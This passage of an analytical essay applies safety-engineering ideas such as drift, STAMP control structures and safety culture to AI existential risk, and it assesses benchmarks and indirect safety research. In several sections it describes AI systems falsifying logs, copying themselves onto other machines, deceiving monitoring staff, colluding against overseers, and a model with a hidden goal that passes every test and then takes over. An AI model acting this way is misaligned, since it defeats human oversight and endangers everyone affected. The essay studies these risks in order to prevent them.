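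Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and airline pilot, developed a similar idea in his 2011 book *Drift into Failure*. He emphasizes that each step is small and seems reasonable to the people taking it because the previous step did no harm. One of his cases is an Alaska Airlines jet that crashed in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. With the regulator's approval, the airline had repeatedly lengthened the interval between lubrications of a screw that controlled the tail, until the threads of the nut around the screw wore away.

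A plant can keep a clean safety record while its risk of disaster rises. Suppose the chance of a disaster starts at 0.1% a year, and every year the managers cut costs in a way that multiplies that chance by 1.3. After ten such cuts, the yearly chance is about 1.4%. But the plant still has about a 95% chance of getting through those ten years without a disaster, so most managers in this position could point to a clean record if anyone questioned the cuts.

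Drift also reduces the benefit of some local improvements. Leveson reports that, in Rasmussen's experience in nuclear safety, people often adapted to a narrow improvement in ways that canceled its benefit. She recommends that organizations monitor both their controls and early signs of increasing risk. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) similarly argues that AI companies should combine tests of models with a hazard analysis of the wider system and continuing checks on whether their controls still work.

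Hendrycks's textbook briefly applies drift to existential risk. It warns that many fairly minor events could accumulate and that moderate harms can become severe. Disinformation and automation, for instance, already cause harm, and in extreme forms could lead to totalitarian government or to people's complete dependence on machines. Risks can also combine. In one example, competition leads an AI company to spend less on information security, a powerful system leaks, and a malicious user releases a deadly pathogen with its help. The textbook adds that war might push governments to give AI more power quickly and without much thought about the consequences.

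The leak is a weak example of drift because it is a chain of four events that merely begins earlier than usual. It would be drift if the company had reduced security in many small steps, treating each year without a leak as evidence that it could go further. Drift is also harder to measure in a civilization than in one organization. Airlines have learned from earlier crashes and near misses roughly where the boundary of safe operation lies, but nobody knows how much society can depend on AI before the change becomes irreversible.

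### Catastrophes that build up gradually

Other authors reached similar conclusions without starting from industrial accidents. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, in which an abrupt event ends or permanently damages civilization, from accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh argues that people who write about existential risk have mostly assumed the decisive kind, and have therefore treated the social harms of AI as a separate subject.

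In her main scenario, set in 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and fake material has made public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, governments are too overwhelmed by crises at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI system in the scenario has the power or the intention to destroy humanity.

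The scenario explains how one harm could make another worse, but two of its steps are less convincing. Kasirzadeh says that a modest disturbance could destroy a weakened society, but the scenario's simultaneous attack on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. She also answers the objection that earlier civilizations recovered from collapse by pointing out that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Interconnection explains why a crisis would spread faster and further, but not why the damage would be permanent, and the world's economies recovered from the pandemic.

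Soon afterwards, the philosopher Adam Bales described a related risk, an AI "polycrisis", in which separate harms such as disinformation and concentrated wealth interact to produce a much larger one. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues also give a related account. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes, and people have fewer ways to put pressure on them. This could happen even if no AI plans to seize power. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because a government that doesn't need taxes from its citizens can more easily ignore what they want.

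| Account | What builds up | Does the catastrophe need a trigger? | Main source of the ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekker | Small departures from safe practice | Yes, but an ordinary disturbance may be enough | Safety science |
| Hendrycks's textbook | Moderate harms and competitive pressures | Not always | Safety engineering |
| Kasirzadeh | Interacting social harms | Yes | General systems analysis |
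| Kulveit and colleagues | Loss of people's economic and political importance | No | Economics and political theory |

These accounts are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Kasirzadeh doesn't build on Leveson's accident model, but she takes her method from Ludwig von Bertalanffy, Jay Forrester and Donella Meadows, and Leveson also traces systems theory to von Bertalanffy. Kulveit and colleagues argue more independently, starting from what gives institutions a reason to serve people. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) later brought these lines of work together. It cites both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh on society's growing dependence on AI, and uses STAMP to help safety practitioners find paths to a loss of control in the systems they are responsible for.

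The gradual accounts often leave open who is supposed to enforce which limit, and safety engineering could add that question. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would watch particular sectors and share data about dangerous combinations, as financial regulators do, alongside central control of the most advanced AI. Their monitoring would supply the feedback in a control structure. The constraints are harder to specify, because Leveson defines a system by its goal, and civilization has no agreed goal from which to derive what it must never do.

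### When the hazard can act on its controllers

Oliver Sourbut's essay *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), which takes its title from Leveson's book, applies her ideas to the loss of control over AI. In 2024 he worked on models of this risk at the UK government's AI Security Institute, starting from her control-structure diagram. He presented the same material at Noeon Research's *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026*.

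"Loss of control" has no settled meaning. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, some researchers use the term only for a permanent loss of human oversight, while others include temporary departures from intended behavior. Sourbut treats loss of control as a process that may have a final point of no return but begins earlier, with a series of failures in the institutions that should have prevented it. These failures might include an agent's escape, a bad court ruling, and a law that a parliament didn't pass in time.

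His simplified structure has an agent and its user at the bottom. Above them are the company's research and monitoring teams, then its leaders, and then society, including regulators, courts and public debate. At each level he asks whether people can observe what is happening, understand it, decide well and act. A company observes its agents through logs, for example, so it can no longer observe an agent that falsifies the logs or copies itself onto other computers. A regulator may receive accurate reports but have too few experts to understand them, or it may understand them but be influenced by the companies it regulates.

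Sourbut argues that AI differs from other hazards because it can act on any level of the hierarchy that is meant to control it. A capable system could spread propaganda among voters, lobby legislators, sabotage research or deceive the staff who monitor it. Each success would weaken the controls and make the next one easier. Automating research could also weaken the controls, even if the AI has no bad intentions. A company that needs fewer researchers has fewer potential whistleblowers, and a small group of leaders can more easily make a rash decision or fall under someone's influence.

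Leveson's diagram already includes influence from below, since it lists lobbying as one of the ways companies communicate with legislators. With AI, the controlled process at the bottom of the diagram could also lobby, which the chemical at Bhopal could not do. Analysts using Leveson's approach usually look for feedback that is missing, late or misunderstood. Those using Sourbut's also have to consider feedback that the process has deliberately falsified. He compares this to security engineering, in which designers expect an opponent to search for weaknesses.

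Sourbut also worries about delay. Leveson notes that standards can take years to develop and may lag behind the technology, and she wants governments to step in when companies fail to keep their products safe. With AI, governments may act too late. Suppose a standard takes three years to write while the capability it is meant to limit doubles every year. When the standard takes effect, systems will be eight times as capable as those it was written for. Sourbut suggests that AI could also help controllers act faster, for instance by tracing which systems produced a piece of content or warning people when someone is manipulating them.

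The essay identifies possible weaknesses without estimating how likely they are. Its theory also seems hard to disprove, because it treats a court ruling, a law and the failure to pass a law all as possible steps toward losing control. To test it, analysts would have to name in advance the controls they expect to weaken, and then check whether those controls did.

### A takeover in one afternoon

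The systems view has the most difficulty with a sudden takeover by a single model. Suppose a company trains a model with a harmful hidden goal. The model behaves well in every test, and the company gives it access to most of the company's computers. One afternoon the model copies itself to thousands of machines elsewhere, cuts off its operators and takes control of enough infrastructure that nobody can ever stop it.

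Alignment seems to decide the outcome, because an aligned model would have caused no disaster that afternoon even with the same managers, deadline and weak regulator. The levels above the model would also have had no time to act. Leveson distinguishes passive controls, such as a containment vessel, which protect people by being there, from active controls, which require someone or something to detect a problem, measure it, diagnose it and respond before the loss occurs. Regulators and courts could not complete those steps in an afternoon, and the company's own staff probably could not either. Kasirzadeh, who wants more attention to gradual risks, accepts that this kind of event would have a different causal structure, with one source and nothing to counterbalance it.

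The case also challenges the claim that safety is emergent. It makes little sense to call a valve safe in isolation, because the rest of the plant determines what happens when it opens or closes. A model that could override everything around it, however, would be harmful in almost any setting where it could act. The more power one component has over the others, the more the whole system behaves like that component.

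A defender of the systems view would start earlier, with the managers who decided to train the AI, chose the tests, set the deadline and approved the access. The AI's hidden goal came from a training process that the company ran, so Leveson would look for inadequate control over development. The managers also had a false model of their own process, since they took good behavior during tests as evidence of good intentions. *Systems analysis AI alignment and the principal agent*, which draws on Leveson, argues that scrutinizing individual components is not enough to prevent misalignment. Even if that is right, such scrutiny could still be essential.

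One study suggests that systems methods can identify the hazards of a future AI but may not provide ways to control them. In *When tomorrow comes*, Stanton, Carden and colleagues modeled an imaginary uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by artificial general intelligence, then "broke" tasks and lines of communication in the model to see what risks would result. They found five categories of risk, two of which, concerning the AI's goals and its superhuman intelligence, were new to conventional safety management. An organization that discovers such a risk can assign someone to control it, but that person will still need an effective technique for doing so.

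The dispute depends partly on whether Leveson's claim about Bhopal, that something else would have caused the disaster if the worker had inserted the safety disk, also applies to AI. If a careless company's first very powerful model happens to be aligned, the company will go on to train a second and a third, and one of them may not be. In that case, how the company is organized matters more than the goals of any particular model. But if the first model helps people keep all later ones under control, the danger arises only once, as in the earlier case of a single transition, and that model's alignment matters far more than any single component does in an ordinary accident.

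Even then, before the afternoon began, the managers could refuse to train the model or deny it the access it needed to take over. They could do this even if their researchers could not tell whether it was aligned or only pretending to be. Either choice would work whatever the model's goals were, provided that no competitor gave a similar model the same access.

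## The argument that indirect work reduces existential risk

Managers who decide whether to give a dangerous system access to their computers do so under conditions that other people created years earlier. Their field may or may not take safety seriously, good tests may be cheap or expensive, and the company may reward or punish staff who report problems. Researchers who improve such conditions work on existential risk indirectly. Hendrycks and Mazeika defend this kind of work in their 2022 guide, and Hendrycks and Woodside defend it at greater length in their posts of the same year. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

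1. Accidents in complex systems have many interacting causes, and some of these are diffuse factors, such as a company's incentives.
2. AI development is a complex system.
3. Improving certain diffuse factors has reduced accidents across many industries.
4. The same improvements will reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI.
5. Researchers who improve these factors therefore reduce existential risk, and reviewers are wrong to demand a direct causal story from every project.

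Hendrycks and his co-authors don't state the step from other industries to existential risk separately, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

Inside an organization, the factors include deadlines, the safety team's resources, the cost of safety features, and alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding to alarms because so many are false. For society as a whole, Hendrycks and Woodside add better reasoning, more concern about rare disasters, a wider circle of moral concern, and keeping malevolent people out of power. They also want more of the leading AI researchers to care about safety, because very few people will direct the most expensive experiments.

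Indirect work could matter because partly reducing many risks can lower the total more than eliminating one. Suppose AI could cause an existential catastrophe in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 1%. A project that eliminates one of them lowers the total from 10% to 9%. A broad improvement that makes all ten a fifth less likely lowers it to 8%, even though nobody could identify which catastrophe it prevented. However, it is hard to find out whether the true effect is a fifth, a fiftieth or nothing.

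### Testing the premises

Leveson's criticism of root causes supports the claim that accidents have many causes. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that a reviewer who demands a direct link will overlook feedback loops, remote causes and "butterfly effects". Such causes are real, but a small change with large and unpredictable effects may increase the risk as easily as reduce it. A researcher who appeals to indirect effects therefore still needs a reason to expect them to reduce the risk.

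The claim that AI development is a complex system is easy to accept because the category is so wide. Hendrycks and Woodside point out that trained models spread each concept over many connections and organize themselves during training, and that the research community also has many interacting parts. But they also count the weather and insect colonies as complex systems. Since incentives matter in some complex systems but play no part in the weather, calling AI development a complex system does not show which factors matter for AI.

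Some of the posts' own lessons cast doubt on their list of factors. The posts cite two maxims from John Gall's book "The Systems Bible": people discover a system's crucial variables by accident, and they usually cannot predict from its structure how it will fail. If that is true of AI, anyone who lists the important factors in advance should expect to have missed some. One reader also objected that scientists successfully break nonlinear systems into parts, as in models of epidemics, and that the posts themselves treat the research community as a set of separate items.

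The record of other industries is better evidence, but it is hard to interpret. A chemical company with a large safety team may also have newer equipment and stricter regulators, so its good record does not show what the team contributed. Some factors also worked by responding to repeated accidents. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that social pressure and regulation often help "retroactively address failure modes", but fixing a failure mode afterwards does not help if the failure was an existential catastrophe.

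Hendrycks and Woodside support the transfer to AI with analogies. Doctors may not know whether smoking caused a particular patient's cancer, but avoiding cigarettes is still a good way to avoid cancer. Similarly, fewer children die as countries grow richer, although a particular child's survival cannot always be attributed to national income. In both cases, however, researchers established the general relationship by counting many outcomes. Hendrycks and Woodside concede that nobody can run a randomized trial of the factors behind existential risk, and that people could observe nothing after an existential catastrophe. They propose relying on factors that have helped in similar contexts, but the dispute is over whether those contexts are similar enough.

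What remains is knowledge of how each factor works. Some mechanisms depend on learning from accidents, while others could work the first time.

| Factor | How it prevents accidents | Does it depend on earlier accidents? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Staff correct a fault after a near miss | Yes, on smaller ones with similar causes |
| Regulation | Companies must meet minimum standards | Often, because many rules follow disasters |
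| Cheaper safety features | Designers include more of them | No |
| Less pressure to deliver | Staff have time to investigate warnings | No |
| Fewer false alarms | Operators keep responding to alarms | Partly, because engineers need examples to tune the alarms |

The transfer is most plausible for cheaper safety features and reduced time pressure. Researchers can already check part of the mechanism, for instance by measuring whether more developers run a test when it costs less. They would still have to show that running the test reduces the risk. A similar assumption failed in medicine. Doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting to save lives, until a trial in the late 1980s found that patients taking either of two of the drugs died more often.

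### Which projects the argument rules out

Stated loosely, the argument would justify almost any work. A faster computer chip makes safety tests cheaper, a more capable model may be better at spotting cyberattacks, and a profitable AI company can afford a larger safety team. Each of these improves a factor on the list but may also speed up the development of dangerous systems.

Hendrycks and Woodside still require a causal link between research and its benefit, though it may be indirect, and they would give no resources to a variable unconnected with the problem. They also warn that indirect research can drift from its purpose if researchers who never shared the original motivation come to value a higher score on some measure for its own sake. They therefore want researchers and funders who care about existential risk to keep checking that the work is relevant. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that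 researchers should measure how much their work increases general capabilities.

Measuring capabilities is the only one of these safeguards whose result an outsider could easily check. It might rule out the more capable model, but it would not rule out a project that is both harmless and useless. The rest depends on the judgment of funders, who may already favor indirect work.

A reasonable standard would require researchers to explain some, but not all, of how their work would reduce existential risk. They could name the factor they hope to change, say whose behavior would change as a result, predict what they should observe within a few years, and state what finding would make them stop. For example, a team building a better alarm might predict that operators will investigate a larger share of warnings, without having to predict which disaster this will prevent.

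### Systemic safety as a research area

Systemic safety is the research area closest to the argument. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe three problems in it and rate each for importance, neglect (how little attention it gets) and tractability (how much progress extra work would bring). The table gives their ratings, which they call rough estimates, on a scale of one to three. It also includes anomaly detection, a problem from the area of monitoring, for comparison.

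| Problem | Importance | Neglect | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning for cyberdefense | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Better decisions by political leaders | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Cyberdefense means tools such as detectors for malicious programs. Hendrycks and Mazeika exclude automated programs that break into systems to test them, because attackers could use those too. Better defenses would make a dangerous model harder to steal, which is a short and checkable path to lower risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika also argue that better defenses reduce the incentive for cyberwarfare, that less cyberwarfare makes conflict between great powers less likely, and that less conflict reduces the pressure to build AI weapons. If each of these three steps had an even chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chain would hold one time in eight. Hendrycks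 and Mazeika also tell reviewers not to demand event chains of this kind.

AI tools for improving leaders' decisions would provide forecasts, raise considerations the leaders had missed, and warn them about inconsistencies in their thinking. Hendrycks and Mazeika are thinking of emergencies such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, when leaders had to act quickly. They call this research area tentative because it may be hard to pursue without advancing general capabilities. A program that forecast world events better than any person would probably also reason well about many other subjects.

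Cooperative AI research aims to build systems that work well with people and with one another, so that they could, for example, jointly restrain an AI that was seeking power. The same skill might help AI systems collude against their human overseers, one of the failure modes Dung and Mai consider. A researcher would have to show that a method encourages helpful cooperation more than collusion.

### Anomaly detection from image classifiers to watchdogs

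Hendrycks and Mazeika use anomaly detection to illustrate their concepts throughout the guide. A detector scores each input or action by how unusual it is, and operators decide which scores should set off an alarm. In 2019, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich published outlier exposure, a method that trains a detector on a varied collection of unusual examples so that it can recognize kinds that were not in its training data.

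As a form of monitoring, a detector is meant to reduce exposure to hazards and trigger fail-safes. It also helps operators identify new failure modes and adds a layer to defense in depth. It may catch unusual behavior before a system drifts into a more dangerous state, which would add to the system's nines of reliability. The diffuse benefits include lower inspection costs and less alarm fatigue, and work on detectors also draws machine learning researchers into safety by giving them a measurable problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika also hope that when a crisis makes lawmakers willing to act, the technique will be mature enough for them to require it.

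Whether better detectors reduce alarm fatigue depends on how rare the danger is. Suppose one in 100,000 of an agent's actions is dangerous, and a detector catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Over a million actions, it will catch about ten dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Operators who find one real problem in a thousand alarms will soon stop checking them. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than about one harmless action in 100,000.

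Hendrycks and Mazeika hope that advanced anomaly detectors will give early warning of rogue AI systems, scan hospitals for new diseases and flag suspicious shipments of weapons parts. These tasks have little in common beyond being called anomaly detection. A program can measure how much a photograph differs from the images it was trained on, but a deceptive AI would try to behave normally. If a model had deceived people from the start, its next deception would not be unusual.

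Hendrycks and Mazeika test whether progress on detection also makes models more capable by plotting image classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, against their ability to detect anomalies. Among ordinary classifiers, the more accurate ones also tend to be better detectors. A researcher who follows this trend by building a more accurate classifier makes it no safer than ordinary progress would have. But some methods improve detection beyond the trend without a substantial gain in accuracy. The plot is therefore good evidence that researchers can improve this safety measure separately from accuracy, at least for image classifiers, but it is not evidence that doing so reduces existential risk.

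By 2026, tests of AI safety had seldom drawn on such research. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and classified 170 as tests of known risks with predetermined triggers. Only five covered what the paper calls "unknown knowns", well-documented problems that safety tests tend to ignore, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs, and only two looked for wholly unforeseen behavior.

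The research could also have had an effect beyond benchmarks, since companies may use detectors to monitor systems after release. But when companies can already describe a danger, such as requests for help with a weapon, it is simpler to train a filter on examples of it. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that this approach sometimes works better, and defend anomaly detection as a way to catch dangers that nobody has thought of. The review by Yu and colleagues suggests that companies still needed a way to do this four years later.

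### The X-Risk Sheet

The guide's appendix contains the X-Risk Sheet, a 15-item questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own papers. In the first part, they explain how the work should reduce existential risk, list its direct and diffuse effects separately, and describe a future situation in which it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. They then tick boxes for warning signs, such as fragile results, dependence on human reliability, and a strong trade-off with economic value.

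In the second part, on capabilities, researchers explain why the work improves safety more than general ability, and name one way it might hasten dangerous AI. They tick further boxes if, for instance, it advances an ordinary capabilities task or makes a model safer only by making it more capable. They can add doubts under the last question. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that no single answer decides whether a project is relevant to existential risk.

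Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five papers, two of them their own. One sheet covers adversarial training, in which researchers train a model on inputs altered to fool it. The questions bring out a real weakness in the method: it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and makes training more expensive. The two researchers therefore ticked the box for competitive pressure and noted that most practical image classifiers don't use adversarial training.

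Other answers are more lenient. For their own paper on Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally, they report that they made a software library generate text more efficiently, which contributed to capabilities research. They still leave the relevant box empty because other tools already offered similar gains. For a theoretical paper on why agents seek power, they answer "N/A" to the question about possible harm, although the question is meant to make researchers look for drawbacks.

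All five sheets are favorable to the papers they cover, as expected, since Hendrycks and Mazeika chose papers that they thought reduced risk. The examples show how to fill in the sheet, but not that it helps anyone reject a project. To test this, independent reviewers could fill in sheets for a mix of strong and weak proposals, without knowing which were which, and check whether their answers distinguished the strong proposals from the weak ones.

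### Safety scores that rise with ability

The sheet includes questions about capabilities because making an AI model safer may also make it more capable, a problem that valve designers don't face. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for an increase in general abilities that is a side effect of safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can have this side effect because people prefer smarter models.

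Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, preferably without advancing general capabilities. Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study certain long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that other people will build those models anyway, and that many neglected problems can be studied without advancing capabilities.

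The proposed "safety-capabilities ratio" is hard to apply literally. A project that adds one point of safety and no capability has an infinite ratio, while one that adds ten points of safety and one of capability has a ratio of ten. Which is better depends on how dangerous the extra capability is, which the ratio doesn't measure.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues investigated how often safety benchmarks measure general ability. They calculated the first principal component of 26 chat models' scores on 12 capabilities benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. This component is the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most, and it accounted for 70.8% of the variation. They used each model's value on it as that model's capabilities score.

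They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' ranking by this score and their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one reverses the other. Ren and colleagues treated values below 40% as low. For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. In the table, which gives some of their results, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

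| Intended subject | Benchmark or measure | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Satisfying people's preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Supervision of systems more capable than people | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Well-judged confidence | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
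| Not simply telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" concluded that around half of safety benchmarks correlate strongly enough with general ability to permit "safetywashing", in which a company presents a more capable model as progress on safety. The correlation can depend heavily on the measure. Calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%, but the Brier score, another common measure of how well a model judges its own confidence, had one of 95.5%. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a model can improve on it without judging its own confidence any better.

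A benchmark that correlates highly with capabilities may still measure something that matters for safety, if capable models really do make fewer dangerous mistakes. Ren and colleagues argue that developers will improve such a property anyway as they build larger models, so safety researchers can usually do more good elsewhere. They also acknowledge that a low correlation does not prove a benchmark is good, since one that gave random scores would have a low correlation too.

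Their boundary of 40% is also imprecise. With 26 independent models, an observed correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 70%, and models from the same company aren't independent. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, where they tested up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks. They found an apparent trade-off between recognizing harmless behavior and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −64% across seven models, but the correlation was 2% across 18 models.

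Wang and colleagues also found that the link with ability depends on how a benchmark is scored. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and decides whether the actions were unsafe. When they weighted safe and unsafe records equally, scores had a 71% correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When they counted only how often models recognized safe records as safe, the correlation was 16%. On the benchmark's official measure, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

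Other benchmarks have problems that a correlation with ability cannot reveal. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had warned about part of BBQ two years earlier. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is nonetheless often the only bias result that companies report for new models.

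More capable AI agents may even be less safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Some evidence also suggests that researchers can improve safety separately from capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agents' failures, reports that training aimed at safe behavior reduced vulnerability substantially more than growth in general ability would predict.

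These studies support the advice to measure capabilities externalities, but they are in tension with the rest of the argument for indirect work. Ren and colleagues warn against using abstract arguments with many steps to decide what makes deep learning safer, and would rather have researchers measure. Much of the case for systemic safety consists of such arguments, although they concern societies instead of neural networks. Measuring a project's effect on capabilities cannot show that it reduces existential risk, because a project can leave capabilities unchanged and still do nothing about that risk.

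### Spreading research over many approaches

Hendrycks and Woodside also conclude that, because AI development is complex, the safety community should work on many problems at once. They compare this to spreading money across investments instead of putting it all into the stock with the highest expected return. As a cautionary example, they say safety researchers once concentrated on reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards, while few worked on the other kinds of deep learning that later advanced fastest.

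One reader replied that the comparison with finance is mistaken. Investors diversify to reduce variance, even if this lowers their expected return. Safety researchers want the largest expected reduction in existential risk, so they have no reason to accept a smaller one for the sake of lower variance. The reply is right about the analogy. A catastrophe either happens or it doesn't, so a community that wants to prevent it should choose the set of projects that makes it least likely, however uncertain each project is.

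That choice may still be diverse if each additional researcher in an area achieves less than the one before. Suppose n researchers in area A reduce existential risk by 0.4√n percentage points, and n researchers in area B reduce it by 0.3√n. If all 100 available researchers work in A, they reduce the risk by 4 points. If 64 work in A and 36 in B, they reduce it by 3.2 + 1.8 = 5 points. The split reduces risk more on average, so preferring it requires no aversion to variance.

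The reader also pointed out that returns can increase. Now suppose that A reduces the risk by 4 points and B by 3, but each only if at least 80 people work on it. Splitting the 100 researchers evenly achieves nothing, so all of them should work on A. Returns might increase this way for an alignment method that is useless until somebody completes it.

Hendrycks and Woodside have a better argument when several things all have to go right. Suppose a safety method has a 50% chance of working, and AI companies have a 10% chance of adopting it if it does. The overall chance of success is then 5%. Raising the chance that the method works by ten percentage points increases the overall chance to 6%, while raising the chance of adoption by the same amount doubles it to 10%. Somebody should therefore work on adoption, even if the technical problem seems more important. The argument supports work on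 every necessary step, but it doesn't justify funding many alternative solutions to one of them.

The right answer also depends on who is choosing. Hendrycks and Woodside accept that an individual may do best to specialize, and the reader who criticized them stressed that people differ greatly in what they are good at. One more researcher hardly changes the returns in a large field, so she can go where her own work will do the most good. A funder who moves hundreds of researchers into one area may use up its best opportunities, and so has to compare what the last researchers to move would achieve there with what they could achieve elsewhere.

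## Safety culture

Hendrycks and Mazeika consider safety culture the most important of the diffuse factors. Safety culture is the attitudes, beliefs and practices concerning safety in an organization or field. Engineers have studied it for about forty years, mostly in organizations that run dangerous equipment, but they still disagree about how to measure it and how far managers can deliberately change it.

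### From Chernobyl to the questionnaire

Aerossurance's *How To Develop Your Organisation's Safety Culture* (2014), a guide from an aviation consultancy, traces the term to the report on the 1986 Chernobyl accident by an expert group that advised the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 1991 the group defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, that make nuclear safety an overriding priority and get each safety issue the attention its significance warrants. The group had first blamed the accident mostly on the operators, but in 1992 it put more of the blame on the reactor's design and on poor safety culture in the Soviet organizations that designed, ran and regulated nuclear plants.

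*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes how haste shaped that culture. The Politburo wanted nuclear plants built faster, and the industry played down their flaws. On the night of the accident, the plant postponed a safety test for hours so that nearby factories had enough power to meet their production quotas. The late shift then ran the test without recognizing the danger.

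The National Academies describe safety culture as the priority an organization gives to safety, as reflected in its assumptions, values, practices and artifacts. They point out that an airline can be completely safe only by not flying, so safety always competes with other goals. But a company can be both very safe and profitable, as the aluminum company Alcoa was under Paul O'Neill between 1989 and 2000. O'Neill said that safety should be a prerequisite, not a priority. Managers can lower a priority when money is short, but they have to meet a prerequisite before work starts.

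Leveson's (2025) tutorial on safety management systems, *Designing an Effective SMS*, separates culture into three layers. The deepest layer contains values and assumptions, such as a belief that safety and productivity conflict. The middle layer contains the organization's rules and practices, and the top layer contains visible artifacts. Leveson warns that changing only the upper two layers has little lasting effect.

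Researchers usually measure safety climate, a shallower concept than safety culture that covers what employees currently perceive about safety at work, such as whether their manager would stop a job to fix a fault. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the idea in 1980 after surveying workers in Israeli factories. Researchers can measure these perceptions with a questionnaire and compare them across workplaces, but they may miss an assumption that everyone shares. For example, staff at a nuclear plant could all agree that their managers care about safety while wrongly believing that the reactor cannot explode.

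### High-reliability organizations

The high-reliability organizations that La Porte studied included aircraft carriers. In a well-known story from the US carrier *Carl Vinson*, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they commended the seaman at a formal ceremony, although his mistake had caused the disruption.

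The organizational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe attribute five habits to high-reliability organizations. Members of these organizations look for small failures, distrust simple explanations, pay attention to front-line work, prepare to recover from errors, and let the people with the most expertise make urgent decisions, whatever their rank. Kroll and colleagues add that such organizations value maintenance as well as innovation and investigate failures to improve the system rather than to punish someone. They also give staff overlapping duties so they can check one another's work, while watching for the confusion that overlap may cause.

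These habits are hard to copy. La Porte titled one of his articles "High Reliability Organizations: Unlikely, Demanding, and At Risk". An aircraft carrier's crew launches and lands planes thousands of times, so its members know what normal operations look like and can spot small departures from them. Staff at an AI company may be supervising a model whose abilities nobody has seen before. They can still praise a colleague who reports her own mistake, but they can't easily recognize an anomaly in a system that has no settled normal behavior.

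Writers on safety culture also disagree about who should be responsible for safety. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wants everyone in an AI company to treat safety as a personal priority. The engineers and consultants interviewed for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022) also saw benefits in making it part of everyone's job. Leveson advises against making everyone responsible, because managers may then push their own duties onto the workforce. The two views are compatible if every employee can report a danger and a named manager must act on the report. Without such a manager, employees may reasonably assume that someone else is dealing with the danger.

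### The claim attributed to Leveson

To show how much culture matters, Hendrycks and Mazeika quote Leveson as calling it "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents". They cite her slides for a 2020 workshop on STAMP. The quotation starts partway through a sentence, so it doesn't show which other factors she was comparing with culture, or whether she meant accidents in general. Workshop slides also tend to state conclusions without the evidence. Leveson has worked in system safety for some 45 years, so her judgment deserves weight, but the quotation is an expert's opinion and not the result of a study that ranked the causes of accidents.

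Her other presentations treat culture as one of several things that managers and governments have to get right. Leveson (2019), in *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, lists it as one of the social controls on a system, along with regulation, insurance, the courts and people's own incentives. The 2025 tutorial describes it as one of three parts of safety management. Culture defines how people should behave, the management structure determines how the organization will achieve this, and an information system gives managers the facts they need. She adds that attempts to change a culture without changing its environment are "doomed to failure". So even if culture matters most, a company can't fix it without also changing its incentives.

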